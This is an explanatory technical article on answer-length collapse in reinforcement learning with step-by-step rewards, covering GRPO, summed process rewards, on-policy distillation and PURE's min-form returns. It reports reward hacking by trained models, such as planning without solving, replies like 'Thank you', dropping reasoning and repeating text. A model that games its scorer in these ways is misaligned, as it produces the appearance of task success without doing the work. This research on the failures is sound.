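# Answer-length collapse in reinforcement learning with step-by-step rewards, and the effect of normalising by length

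## How step rewards become training updates

Answer-length collapse is a training failure in which a language model's responses shrink until they lack content that the task needs. It occurs in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model writes responses, a checker or a second model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the first model to make high-scoring text more likely. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics problems with a separate score for each step of a solution. The models trained on those scores alone ended up answering problems with replies such as "Thank you." Step-by-step scoring can also cause the opposite failure, in which responses add steps without solving more problems.

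Faulty scores explain part of the collapse in answer length. The rest comes from the arithmetic that turns scores into model updates. This arithmetic involves a sum, a subtraction and usually one or two divisions, each of which can favour stopping early or carrying on.

### Policy, tokens and rewards

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the prompt and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. In reinforcement learning, the rule that assigns these probabilities is called the policy, written π. The response is everything the model writes for one prompt, including its reasoning and final answer. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) maps this process onto textbook reinforcement learning: the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the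 new state is the old one with that token added at the end. A special end-of-sequence token closes the response. The model generates this token in the same way as any other, so training that shifts token probabilities also shifts the probability of stopping.

An outcome reward is one number for the whole response. In mathematics it is usually 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this reward verifiable because a rule can check the match. A process reward is a number for a single step. Process rewards are dense, meaning they arrive throughout the response.

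Process rewards are attractive because they score individual steps. If a twenty-step solution has one slip in step six, an outcome reward gives it 0 without identifying the faulty step. Cheng and colleagues found that runs with process rewards needed only about 30% of the training iterations to match the accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, of a run with verifiable rewards alone. They got this result only after replacing the usual sum of step rewards with a different rule. They also note that the developers of DeepSeek-R1, a well-known reasoning model, had listed step scoring among their unsuccessful attempts.

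### How a process reward model scores a partial solution

Step scores usually come from a process reward model (PRM), a second model trained to judge steps. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) built one at OpenAI from human labels. Annotators marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, producing 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The PRM learned to predict each step's label at the step's last token.

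In one example problem, a fraction equals 2/5 and its denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator. The solution calls the numerator x, sets x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, cross-multiplies to get 5x = 2(3x − 7), expands this to 5x = 6x − 14, and finds x = 14. For the line 5x = 2(3x − 7), the PRM's score is its predicted probability that the line is correct. Its input is the problem and the solution up to that line, so later lines cannot affect the score.

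Lightman and colleagues used these scores to rank solutions, not to train a model. GPT-4 wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each problem, and they selected the one with the highest product of the PRM's step probabilities. The selected solution was correct on 78.2% of the test problems. Multiplying the probabilities penalises longer solutions even when their steps are just as good, since ten steps at 0.95 each give 0.60 and twenty give 0.36. Lightman and colleagues call this bias slight, and scoring each solution by its worst step gave almost the same result, 77.6%. The bias can have more effect in reinforcement learning than in ranking solutions that are already written, because the model can learn over thousands of updates to write what scores well.

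Training also requires a rule for turning a probability into a reward, and this rule varies. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the logarithm of the probability that a step is correct. A step at 0.9 then receives −0.11, a step at 0.5 receives −0.69, and no step can receive more than zero. The PRM of Cheng and colleagues gives negative scores to steps that look wrong and can give positive scores to others. An ordinary good step may therefore raise the total reward in one training run and lower it in another, even though both use "PRM rewards".

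### Return-to-go, baseline and advantage

A token can influence only the rewards that come after it. The return-to-go therefore counts the rewards from one point to the end of the response and leaves out the earlier ones:

Gₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + rₙ

General treatments of reinforcement learning reduce the weight of later rewards with a discount factor below 1. Shen and colleagues set this factor to 1 for language models because every response ends, so the sum of rewards stays finite.

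Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, use this notation for both outcome and process rewards. An outcome reward R is assigned to the last token and every earlier token gets zero, so the return-to-go Gₜ equals R at every position. Process rewards are assigned to the last token of each step, so Gₜ is the sum of the rewards for the current step and all later ones. If a response has three steps with rewards 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8, Gₜ is 2.1 for tokens in the first step, 1.2 in the second and 0.8 in the third.

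On its own a return of 2.1 says little. It is a good result if the model usually gets 1.5 from that point and a poor one if it usually gets 2.5. Algorithms therefore subtract a reference value, the baseline b, and call the difference the advantage:

Aₜ = Gₜ − b

The advantage of token a in state s is A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the average return from state s and Q(s, a) is the average return when the model picks token a there and then continues as usual. The update multiplies Aₜ by the gradient of log π(yₜ | prompt and earlier tokens), the direction in parameter space that makes token yₜ more likely. The update therefore pushes the token's probability up when Aₜ is positive and down when it is negative.

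Subtracting a baseline makes the updates less noisy without changing their expected direction, as long as the baseline depends only on the state and not on the token the model picks there. Wang and colleagues prove that the direction is unchanged because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so a push of equal size on every token cancels out on average. This guarantee does not cover a baseline that varies with what the model goes on to write, such as how many steps it takes.

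### One GRPO update

The older standard algorithm, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), estimates V(s) with a second network about as large as the model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops that network. Instead, it samples several responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per prompt, but four are enough to show the calculation.

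Let the prompt be the fraction problem, and let a rule check the final answer. Two of the four responses end in 14 and two do not, which gives outcome rewards of 1, 0, 0, 1. GRPO converts each reward Rᵢ into an advantage by group standardisation:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

- The mean is (1 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.5.
- Subtracting it leaves +0.5, −0.5, −0.5, +0.5.
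- Each of these squares to 0.25, so the variance is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.5.
- Dividing by 0.5 gives advantages of +1, −1, −1, +1.

This calculation follows Shen and colleagues, who divide the sum of squares by the number of responses. Code that divides by one less than that number, as the sample standard deviation does, would give ±0.87.

Every token in a response then receives that response's advantage. The update raises the probability of every token in the two correct responses, including idle remarks and the end-of-sequence token. It lowers the probability of every token in the two wrong responses, including any lines that were correct.

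Dividing by the standard deviation makes the size of a response's advantage depend on how the other responses in its group scored. If only one of the four had been correct, the mean would be 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the correct response would get +1.73 and each incorrect one −0.58. If all four are right, or all four wrong, the numerator and denominator are both zero. Shen and colleagues describe the usual remedies, which are to add a small constant to the denominator or skip the group. With either remedy, the model learns nothing from that prompt in that round.

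GRPO's training objective multiplies each token's advantage by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one. Clipping removes the incentive to move that ratio too far from 1. The objective averages the result over the tokens in each response, dividing by the response's length, and then averages over the responses in the group. A separate penalty keeps the model close to a reference copy of itself.

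*DeepSeekMath* also describes a version for process rewards. It pools the step rewards from all the responses in the group and standardises each one using the pool's mean and standard deviation. A token's advantage is then the sum of the standardised rewards for its own step and all later steps, so tokens in different steps of the same response can have different advantages.

### Three lengths

Researchers use "length" for three quantities, often without distinguishing them. Response length is the number of tokens the model writes. Step count is the number of segments that receive their own reward. Final-answer length counts only the tokens that state or present the solution.

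Step boundaries are a convention that differs from paper to paper. Lightman and colleagues trained their model to put each step on a new line. Cheng and colleagues split the text at blank lines. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) splits the reasoning before the final answer into blocks of roughly equal token count. The number of steps then rises with the number of tokens up to a maximum, beyond which additional tokens make the blocks longer.

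Step count tracks token count much more loosely when steps are split at blank lines. In one setting that Cheng and colleagues describe, the model stopped writing blank lines, so its whole response counted as a single step with an excessive number of tokens. *Beyond Token Length* (2025) notes that among ordinary responses, too, a longer one may contain fewer steps than a shorter one.

A model can also keep earning rewards for its final answer after it stops writing out its reasoning. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a model trained to pick the better of two research ideas, with rewards for the right label and the right format but none for steps. Late in training, at around 24,000 iterations, its responses grew sharply, then fell to nine tokens and stayed there, with the label intact but the reasoning gone. Rewards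 dipped, then returned to about their earlier level. The paper classes this as reward hacking, which is fair if the reasoning was part of the task, though a user who wanted only the label would have lost little.

In other tasks, the final answer is the whole product. *How2Everything* (2026) trained models to write how-to instructions and computed a length reward on the text of the final answer, which is rare. Without that reward, two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models averaged 130 and 149 tokens, compared with 97 in the reference instructions. With it, they averaged 98 and 97. Both models scored higher on the paper's own benchmark without the length reward (54.4 against 43.5 for the smaller model), which the paper attributes to verbosity that exploits the scoring.

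Few studies report final-answer length, so when response length falls, readers often can't tell whether the model has shortened its reasoning, its answer or both.

### Where length enters the calculation

Length can affect the update at five points:

1. The sum of step rewards gains a term with every extra step, and that term enters the return-to-go of every token before it.
2. The baseline is an average, and its value depends on whether the algorithm averages over responses, steps or tokens.
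3. Dividing by the spread of rewards in the group puts small differences on the same scale as large ones, including differences that come only from the number of steps.
4. Dividing the return by a count of steps or tokens turns total reward into average reward, as in one of the reward schemes in *ScalePRM* (2025), and the result is a length-normalised return.
5. Dividing the training loss by the number of tokens in each response, as GRPO does, changes how much each token's term weighs and leaves its advantage as it was, although researchers call this length normalisation too.

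## Why adding up step rewards favours shorter or longer responses

Suppose each further step of a response adds an expected reward of c to the total, and stopping adds nothing. The model can then raise its expected total by ending the response sooner if c is negative, or by continuing if c is positive, whether or not the extra steps help to solve the problem.

When longer reasoning solves more problems, the outcome reward counteracts the push towards shorter responses from a negative c. For example, if a model solves a problem with probability 0.6 in ten steps and 0.2 in two, and a correct answer earns an outcome reward of 1, the expected total reward is 0.6 + 10c for the ten-step response and 0.2 + 2c for the two-step one.

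| Reward per step (c) | Ten steps | Two steps | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | −0.4 | 0.0 | Two steps |
| −0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Equal |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | Ten steps |
| +0.1 | 1.6 | 0.4 | Ten steps |

The eight extra steps raise the probability of success by 0.4, or 0.05 per step. If the penalty is more than 0.05 per step, the shorter response has a higher expected total reward, even though it succeeds only 20% of the time and the longer one succeeds 60% of the time.

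At c = +0.1 the better response scores higher, but its higher success rate accounts for only 0.4 of its 1.2 lead. Thirty steps that never reach the answer would earn 3.0, almost twice the total of the ten-step solution. With a positive c, only the limit on response length stops the number of steps from growing.

The same comparison applies partway through a response. Once the model has written two steps, their rewards no longer count towards the return-to-go, so the expected return is 0.2 from stopping and 0.6 + 8c from continuing. The break-even is again c = −0.05. An ordinary baseline doesn't help either. At c = −0.1 the two totals average −0.2, so subtracting their average gives the long response −0.2 and the short one +0.2, and training still favours the short one.

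Summing step rewards can create a length bias when responses have different numbers of steps. If every response had exactly ten steps, adding 0.1 to each step reward would add 1 to every total and leave the ranking unchanged. When the model chooses the number of steps, the same change adds more to longer responses, so the zero point of the reward scale can affect the ranking.

### A stop-or-continue model

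In *ProRL*, Hou, Mei and colleagues (2026) worked out how a positive c affects training over time, in recommendation rather than text generation. Their system builds a path of up to ten items that leads a user's taste towards a chosen target, for instance from science fiction to comedy through an animated film with elements of both. A simulated user scores the path, and the reward for each step is the change in that score when the system adds an item.

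Hou and colleagues trained separate policies on three such scores, using a film dataset and a book dataset, and repeated each run five times. Within a few hundred updates, the paths had grown to the ten-item limit in every setting, and the system was recommending nearly the same path to everyone. The average step reward was positive for all three scores.

Their Theorem A.1 leaves out the choice of items and keeps only the decision to stop. It makes four assumptions:

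- At every step the policy stops with the same probability p, which depends on one trainable number θ through the sigmoid function, p = σ(θ).
- Every path has at least one step and at most L_max.
- Among paths that reach step t, the expected reward for that step is μₜ. Each μₜ is at least some positive number μ_min and stays the same throughout training.
- Training follows the exact gradient of the expected total reward, in continuous time.

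A path reaches step t only if the policy has declined to stop t − 1 times, which happens with probability (1 − p)ᵗ⁻¹. The expected total is therefore

J = μ₁ + μ₂(1 − p) + μ₃(1 − p)² + … , up to step L_max.

Every term after the first shrinks as p rises, so gradient ascent always lowers p. By the theorem, p keeps falling towards zero and is eventually at most K/s after training time s, for some constant K, while the expected path length approaches L_max. The decline slows because the sigmoid is nearly flat when p is small. Once p is below one half, 1/p grows by at least μ_min/4 per unit of training time, where μ_min is the minimum step reward, so doubling μ_min halves the proof's upper bound on the time p takes to fall by a given amount.

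Hou and colleagues call this outcome "length collapse", by which they mean paths that run to the *maximum* length. Answer-length collapse is the opposite.

The proof covers only positive μₜ, but the formula for J also applies to negative values. If every μₜ is negative, J rises with p, so training pushes p towards 1 and the path shrinks to a single step.

Reasoning tasks often combine small costs along the way with a large reward at the end. Suppose steps two to nine each cost 0.1 and step ten brings 1.5. Completing all ten steps then earns 0.7 more than stopping at step one. Yet a policy that starts with a probability p = 0.5 of stopping at each step almost never reaches step ten, so the costs of the early steps dominate the gradient of J and push p up. A policy that starts with p = 0.05 reaches step ten often enough for the gradient to push p down. Training can therefore shorten responses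 even when the full-length response has the higher total reward, if the model initially stops early too often.

Hou and colleagues argue that early in training, sampled paths differ more often in length than in quality, so the policy learns to extend its paths before it learns to choose good items, and then gets stuck. They grant that the best possible paths may well be long.

Hou and colleagues also varied c directly. On the book data, with a single score as the reward, they divided each step reward by its standard deviation and then subtracted a fixed amount. With nothing subtracted, paths ran to about ten items. Subtracting 0.6 made the length swing from one epoch to the next, subtracting 0.8 cut paths to about one item, and subtracting 1.0 left them nearly empty. Changing this one constant, with the same data and training method, took paths from the longest possible to almost nothing.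 The policy was a small network with about two million parameters, so the thresholds can't be carried over to language models. Their remedy is to subtract the measured average step reward instead of a hand-picked number.

### Which step rewards are positive and which are negative

The sign of c follows partly from how a training run turns a judgement of a step into a number.

| Step reward | Range | Effect when summed |
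|---|---|---|
| PRM probability that the step is correct | 0 to 1 | Favours more steps |
| Logarithm of that probability | Zero or below | Favours fewer steps |
| Score minus a reference value | Both signs | Depends on how good the steps are |
| Teacher's log-probability minus the student's | Both signs, zero or below on average | Favours fewer tokens |

When raw probabilities are used as step rewards, even a bad step raises the total. A step to which the PRM gives a 0.05 probability of being correct still adds 0.05, so twenty such steps add as much as a correct final answer.

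With logarithms, even a good step lowers the total. Ten steps at 0.9 lower it by 1.05, and two lower it by 0.21. In the example above, the ten-step response would total −0.45 and the two-step one −0.01, so the short response has the higher total even though the PRM is 90% confident in every step of both. The break-even value is about −0.05 per step, the logarithm of 0.95, so the ten-step response has the higher total only if its steps typically score above 0.95.

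The effect on length is harder to predict when scores are centred. If a run subtracts 0.5 from each probability, a step at 0.9 gets a reward of 0.4 and a step at 0.3 gets −0.2. For a weak model whose steps mostly look wrong, c is then negative, but it may become positive as the steps improve. The pressure on length can therefore reverse during a run even if the reward formula stays the same. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Process Advantage Signal Shaping*, call the dependence of length on the sign of the signal the "cumulative trap".

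Researchers in robotics and control met the problem earlier, in adversarial imitation learning. In this method, an agent learns from demonstrations by trying to fool a second network, the discriminator, which estimates the probability D that a given action came from the expert. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, pointed out that one common reward, −log(1 − D), is never negative, so the agent gains by prolonging the episode. Another, log D, is never positive, so the agent gains by ending it. Either bias can look like successful imitation if it suits the task. For example, favouring long episodes suits a walking task in which an episode ends when the robot falls. The bias arose because everything after the end of an episode implicitly counted as zero reward. The researchers fixed this by having the discriminator also learn a reward for the state after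 the end.

### On-policy distillation as a step reward

The teacher-student reward in the last row of the table comes from on-policy distillation. A student model writes a response, and a fixed teacher model, usually a stronger one, scores every token of it. The reward for token yₜ is

rₜ = log π_teacher(yₜ | prompt and earlier tokens) − log π_student(yₜ | prompt and earlier tokens).

On-policy distillation trains a student model on text that the student writes. The aim is to reduce the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. *MiniLLM* (2023) used this objective to train smaller language models. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) treats the training as ordinary policy optimisation with a reward derived from the teacher. A token's reward is positive when the teacher assigns it a higher probability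 than the student does.

A single token can have a positive reward, but the average reward at any point in the text is never above zero, and it is zero only where the student and teacher assign the same probabilities. For example, if the student gives two possible tokens a probability of 0.5 each and the teacher gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the first token gets a reward of +0.47 and the second −0.92. The student picks them equally often, so its average reward is −0.22, the negative of the KL divergence.

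Each additional token therefore lowers the summed reward on average. *Trust Region Policy Distillation* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the summed objective as the expected response length multiplied by the mean reward per token. When this mean is negative, the student can increase the product by agreeing with the teacher more closely or by writing less.

The end-of-sequence token limits the pressure towards short responses, because the teacher scores it like any other token. If the student stops with probability 0.1 at a point where the teacher would stop with probability 0.0001, the reward for stopping is −6.9. That is a large penalty for one token, but 1,000 more tokens at an average of −0.01 each would total −10, so stopping early still gives a higher total reward. The pressure fades as the student comes to match the teacher. A student that matched it exactly would receive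 no penalty for continuing and would have the teacher's distribution of lengths. Any bias towards short responses would therefore occur before the student matches the teacher, and could last if the student is too small ever to do so.

### Discounting and immediate credit

A discount factor γ below 1 limits the sum of step rewards. If each step earns a reward of c, the discounted total over all remaining steps cannot exceed c/(1 − γ), or 10c at γ = 0.9, however long the response is. This removes much of the incentive to pad the response.

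Discounting helps less against collapse, because it also shrinks the outcome reward at the end. With γ = 0.9 and c = +0.1, the ten-step response in the earlier example has a return 0.51 higher than the two-step one, measured from the first step, compared with 1.2 higher without discounting. At c = −0.1, its return is 0.41 lower, almost the same as the 0.40 gap without discounting. The break-even value of c moves from −0.05 to about −0.01, so a smaller penalty is enough to favour the short response. Discounting only the step rewards moves the break-even value in the opposite direction, to about −0.09.

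Setting γ to zero credits each token with only its own reward. An outcome reward would then reach only the last token, but distillation can work this way because the teacher scores every token. Xie and colleagues describe this as common practice and give two reasons for it: the summed return has high variance and an "inherent length bias".

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When EOS Tokens Disagree*, calculated what immediate credit does to the decision to stop. They compared the expected update to the stop token's logit, the number from which the model computes the token's probability, with and without the later rewards. At any given point in the text, the version with later rewards pushes the logit up by an extra amount

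p × C,

where p is the student's probability of stopping there and C is the divergence from the teacher that the student can expect after its next token. If p is 0.1 and C is 5, the extra push is 0.5.

Summing the step rewards makes stopping more likely indirectly, by penalising the tokens that continue the response. No rewards follow the stop token, so its own credit is unchanged, but the credit for a continuing token includes the penalties that come after it. As the probabilities of continuing tokens fall, the probability of stopping rises, since all the probabilities must add up to 1. Crediting each token with only its immediate reward removes the later penalties. Yang and colleagues call the resulting difference a relative bias, because the update may still favour stopping if the teacher does, but less than it would with the full sum. Their proof assumes exact, unclipped updates and a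 single stop token that both models use in the same way.

### Lengths measured under on-policy distillation

With immediate credit, a student model should have little incentive to shorten its responses. Measurements from 2026 mostly show responses getting longer, often disastrously so, though the lack of a penalty for future tokens seems to be a minor reason.

In *Demystifying OPD*, Luo, Chuang and colleagues (2026) trained three student-teacher pairs on mathematics problems, crediting each token with its immediate reward. Training went well at first, but then the share of training responses that hit the length limit rose to nearly 100% within about 30 steps, from roughly a quarter for the larger students and a half for the smallest. Between 30% and 60% of responses ended in long stretches of repeated text, and accuracy on held-out problems fell sharply.

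Repetition earned good rewards. Once a passage starts repeating itself, its next word is easy to predict, and in these runs the probability the teacher gave that word rose more than the student's did. After the collapse, repeated tokens made up about 30% of the text and had an average advantage four to nine times that of other tokens. According to Luo and colleagues, they had larger advantages all along but were too rare to matter until the student began producing many of them. The average reward per token over a whole response can therefore hide a kind of text that earns much higher rewards than the rest.

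Yang and colleagues found a more mundane cause in their own runs. Their main student, a Qwen3 base model, ended its responses with an end-of-text marker, while the teacher, a Qwen3 model trained for conversation, gave a higher probability to an end-of-message marker. Each time the student stopped with its usual marker, the teacher gave that marker a low probability and the student received a negative reward. The student gave the teacher's marker a probability of around 10⁻¹¹, so it hardly ever sampled it and couldn't learn to use it. The student's probability of stopping with its own marker, measured at the end of its responses, fell from about 0.8 to near zero. Many responses contained the correct answer early on and then repeated themselves until they ran out of tokens.

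Adding the second marker to the list of tokens that end generation made almost no difference. Counting the two markers as one stop action in the reward brought response lengths close to the teacher's for Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, but only partly closed the gap for Llama 3.2.

Two changes in length remained after that correction. Responses still grew for a while early in training before shrinking again. This fits the p × C calculation, since the student is furthest from the teacher at that point, but Yang and colleagues offer this explanation only as a plausible contributor. In a model called K2-Horizon, distilled from its pretraining checkpoint, responses also grew to the limit a second time late in the run, which they don't explain.

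Larger models show similar symptoms. *SimpleOPD* (2026) reports sharp growth in response length, with more truncation and repetition, in Intern-S2-Preview and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Task scores improved modestly for the first model and got worse for the second. One of the paper's two remedies leaves special tokens out of the distillation loss. In two of its three versions, *Mitigating the Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation* (2026) instead adds the stop tokens to the set that the teacher scores at every position, so that the student gets a training signal about stopping even where the teacher gives stopping a low probability.

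Distillation can also hold length down. Before distillation, the base model in *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026) hit a limit of 27,648 tokens on 97% of its attempts at problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. In the paper's comparison of training data, the selected distilled checkpoints were already below the limit. One reverse-KL run later collapsed, and the share of responses at the limit rose before accuracy fell, which makes length a useful early warning.

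*When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026) describes a run that combined a teacher's scores with an outcome reward whose gradient was about 10,000 times larger. The teacher's influence disappeared, responses grew steadily as the model repeatedly checked its answer, and the reward fell to 0.072. Rescaling the two signals to comparable size raised the reward to 0.822 and stopped the growth in length. The teacher's scores penalised the repeated checking, which had no effect on the outcome reward.

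None of this tests the prediction that summed teacher rewards shorten responses. The runs by Luo and colleagues and the main runs by Yang and colleagues used immediate credit, which removes most of the effect by design. These runs do show that rewards for particular tokens, especially the stop token and repeated text, can determine length without summing.

### Dense rewards that leave length alone

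Rewarding every step need not favour any length, for example if the step rewards are shares of a single score for the whole response. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) divides a reward model's score for a finished response among its tokens, in proportion to the reward model's attention to each. The shares add up to 1, so a response with a score of 1 receives a total reward of 1 whether it has five tokens or five hundred. Any preference for length must then come from the reward model's score.

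Dividing a score equally among a response's tokens makes the total reward independent of length, but the return-to-go, which sums the rewards from a given token onward, can still depend on it. Suppose a response scores 1. If it ends at token five, each token's share is 0.2, and so is the return-to-go at token five. If it continues to token ten and still scores 1, each share is 0.1, and the return-to-go at token five is 0.6. Continuing therefore earns three times the return of stopping, even though both responses have the same score. This happens because the extra tokens shrink the shares of the first four, which the return-to-go at token five excludes. With a negative score, the same arithmetic favours stopping. Crediting every token with the whole total avoids the problem but loses the finer credit that the method was meant to supply.

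Potential-based shaping gets round this by paying for each step at the moment the model writes it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) introduced it in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer chooses a function Φ, the potential, that gives a value to every partial response, for example a PRM's estimate of the chance of success from there. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

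F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

With γ = 1, the extra rewards telescope. Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so the sum is the final potential minus the initial one. The initial potential is the same for every response being compared because they share a prompt. If the final potential is also the same for every response, usually zero, then shaping adds the same amount to all of them and can't change which is best.

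Suppose the potential is 0.2 at the prompt, 0.5 after one step and 0.8 after two. If the response stops there and the potential drops to zero, the extra rewards are +0.3, +0.3 and −0.8, which total −0.2. If the response continues for two more steps, with potentials of 0.7 and 0.9, before stopping, the extra rewards are +0.3, +0.3, −0.1, +0.2 and −0.9, which also total −0.2. The return-to-go of the extra rewards from the end of step two is likewise the same, −0.8, whether the response stops or continues.

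The final drop to zero is easy to leave out because it looks like a large penalty for finishing. Without it, the short response receives 0.6 and the longer one 0.7, so training rewards a model for continuing to write if it can keep raising the PRM's estimate. A response cut off by the length limit needs the same drop, or the model can avoid it by running out of tokens.

Chan and colleagues present their method as potential-based shaping to prove that it doesn't change which policy is best. Their potential ends at the response's score instead of zero, so the plain version of the method doubles the total, which is harmless because the ranking of responses stays the same. The proof also treats the final score and the attention shares as known from the start, but while the model is sampling tokens, both depend on text it hasn't written yet. This can produce the discrepancy between 0.2 and 0.6.

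Each step reward used by Hou and colleagues is the change in the path's score, so these rewards also telescope, adding up to the final score. Yet their paths ran to the limit. The final score was the objective in those runs, so no reset cancels it, and it tended to rise with every added item. Splitting it into steps did not change the existing preference for length.

Ng, Harada and Russell's guarantee covers which policy is best under the summed reward, but not what an algorithm does to that sum afterwards. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) shows that in GRPO, a shaping term that barely changes the return can still dominate the standardised advantage.

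## How very short responses earn high step scores

A line such as "First, we simplify the expression" contains no error, so a PRM trained to spot errors tends to give it a high score, even though nothing has been simplified yet. This is a shortcut reward: the model being trained can earn it without doing the work that the designer wanted to measure. If steps that do real work score lower or less reliably than harmless remarks, training moves the model towards the remarks.

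Cheng and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) describe how this happened in their own runs. They mainly blame the summing of step scores, but some of their own results, and more of the later ones, point to the scores themselves.

### The PURE experiments

Cheng and colleagues call their method PURE, short for process supervised reinforcement learning. They first trained a PRM on PRM800K, the 800,000 human step labels collected by Lightman and colleagues. They started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model for mathematics.

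This PRM did well on the usual tests. On ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding the first wrong step in a solution, its average F1 score was 57.5, one point above the previous best. F1 here combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on sound ones. When the PRM chose among 1,024 solutions to each problem in the MATH dataset, its choices were right 62.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for a majority vote.

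They then used it to train three models: Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The training set held about 8,000 of the harder MATH problems. Each update used 64 problems, with eight responses to each and a limit of 8,192 tokens per response. There were three reward settings:

- PRM scores only, with no reference answers.
- Verifiable rewards only.
- PRM scores for every problem, plus verifiable rewards for a random tenth of the problems, about 800.

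The baseline came from RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which compares each response with the other seven for the same problem. Unlike GRPO, RLOO doesn't divide by the spread of rewards in the group.

### Planning without solving

One failure is describing a solution without carrying it out. Cheng and colleagues explain it with a nine-step response from a real training run. The first three steps are what they call thinking, and the other six are the solution. The returns below leave out the baseline, and the step scores follow from them by subtraction.

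| Step | Kind | PRM score | Summed return-to-go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thinking | 0.97 | 2.54 |
| 2 | Thinking | 0.75 | 1.57 |
| 3 | Thinking | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| 4 | Solution | 0.90 | −0.17 |
| 5 | Solution | −0.53 | −1.07 |
| 6 | Solution | 0.70 | −0.54 |
| 7 | Solution | −0.70 | −1.24 |
| 8 | Solution | −0.22 | −0.54 |
| 9 | Solution | −0.32 | −0.32 |

The PRM gives lower scores to the steps that contain errors, but the summed returns are positive for all three thinking steps and negative for every step after them. The update therefore makes the thinking more likely and the solution less likely. Even step 4, a solution step that scored 0.90, has a negative return because of later errors.

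Stopping after step 3 would have earned 2.71 in total, slightly more than the 2.54 for the whole response. The six solution steps average −0.03 each, so c from the previous section is just below zero for these steps. If they had scored 0.90 each, they would have added 5.4. The incentive to leave a problem unsolved is therefore strongest where the model usually gets the solution wrong.

The baseline may also contribute to the collapse. PURE subtracts the same number at every position in a response, whereas the return-to-go depends heavily on position. With a baseline that estimated the usual return from each point, as PPO's second network does, training would favour the thinking steps only if they led to better results than usual. Cheng and colleagues tried such a network only with their replacement for the sum, so their runs don't separate the effect of summing from that of a fixed baseline.

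In one example of this failure, the model had to find the value of 1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°, which is 12. It wrote seven steps with headings, proposing to rewrite the terms with identities, convert cotangents to tangents, look for relationships between the angles and finally add everything up. It never calculated a number or gave a final answer. A chart of response length might not reveal this failure, because seven paragraphs of planning can be as long as a solution. Cheng and colleagues give examples of the behaviour but don't report how often it occurred.

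On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on summed scores collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80 the model averaged about 30 on five mathematics benchmarks, down from 39.5 before training. A run that added verifiable rewards for a tenth of the problems collapsed at the same point. The project's published training records, *Logs of PURE*, show that by update 300 in the summed run, the total of the step scores had risen while the share of correct answers had fallen to almost zero.

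In the same logs, training on summed step scores was stable when all 8,000 problems had reference answers. It reached an average of 51.2, compared with 50.9 for PURE's replacement for the sum with the same number of answers. Summing harmed training when PRM scores were all or nearly all of the reward, but did no visible harm when every problem also had a reliable outcome reward.

### Taking the minimum instead of the sum

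The replacement is the score of the worst step. Cheng and colleagues took the idea from the selection of finished solutions, where researchers commonly rank each solution by its lowest step score. Let w be the position of the worst step in a response of n steps. The min-form return is

Gₜ = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) if t ≤ w, and Gₜ = 0 if t > w.

For the earlier three-step example, with rewards of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8, the min-form gives returns of 0.4, 0.4 and 0 instead of 2.1, 1.2 and 0.8. Every step up to and including the worst one receives the worst score, because those steps led to it. The step after it receives 0.

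In practice PURE uses a smooth approximation. It multiplies each reward by a weight that is larger for lower scores,

rᵢ* = rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T),

and then sums the results as usual, so existing training code needs no other change. The temperature T controls how closely the sum matches the true minimum. At T = 0.1, the value used in training, the three returns are 0.41, 0.40 and 0.01.

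Cheng and colleagues show the calculation for the nine-step response with T = 1. Every return is negative, and the most negative is −0.32 at step 5, the first wrong step. The first thinking step gets −0.14, so the update no longer promotes the opening of a failed solution. This is closer to what an outcome reward would do with a wrong answer.

Using the minimum step score also limits the reward a response can earn. If every score lies between −1 and 1, thirty steps can sum to anything between −30 and 30, but their minimum stays between −1 and 1. Adding good steps to a response can't raise its minimum, so the model gains nothing by padding.

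The min-form removes the reward for padding, but an extra step can still lower the minimum. Suppose each step independently has a 90% chance of scoring 0.9 and a 10% chance of scoring −0.5. A one-step response then has an expected return of 0.76. A ten-step response has a 65% chance of containing at least one bad step, which reduces its expected return to −0.01.

The next table compares the two rules on the nine-step response above and on two invented cases. One is a version of that response in which all six solution steps score 0.90. The other is a single harmless phrase that scores 0.97, as the first thinking step did.

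| Response | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Nine steps with errors | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| The three thinking steps alone | 2.71 | 0.75 |
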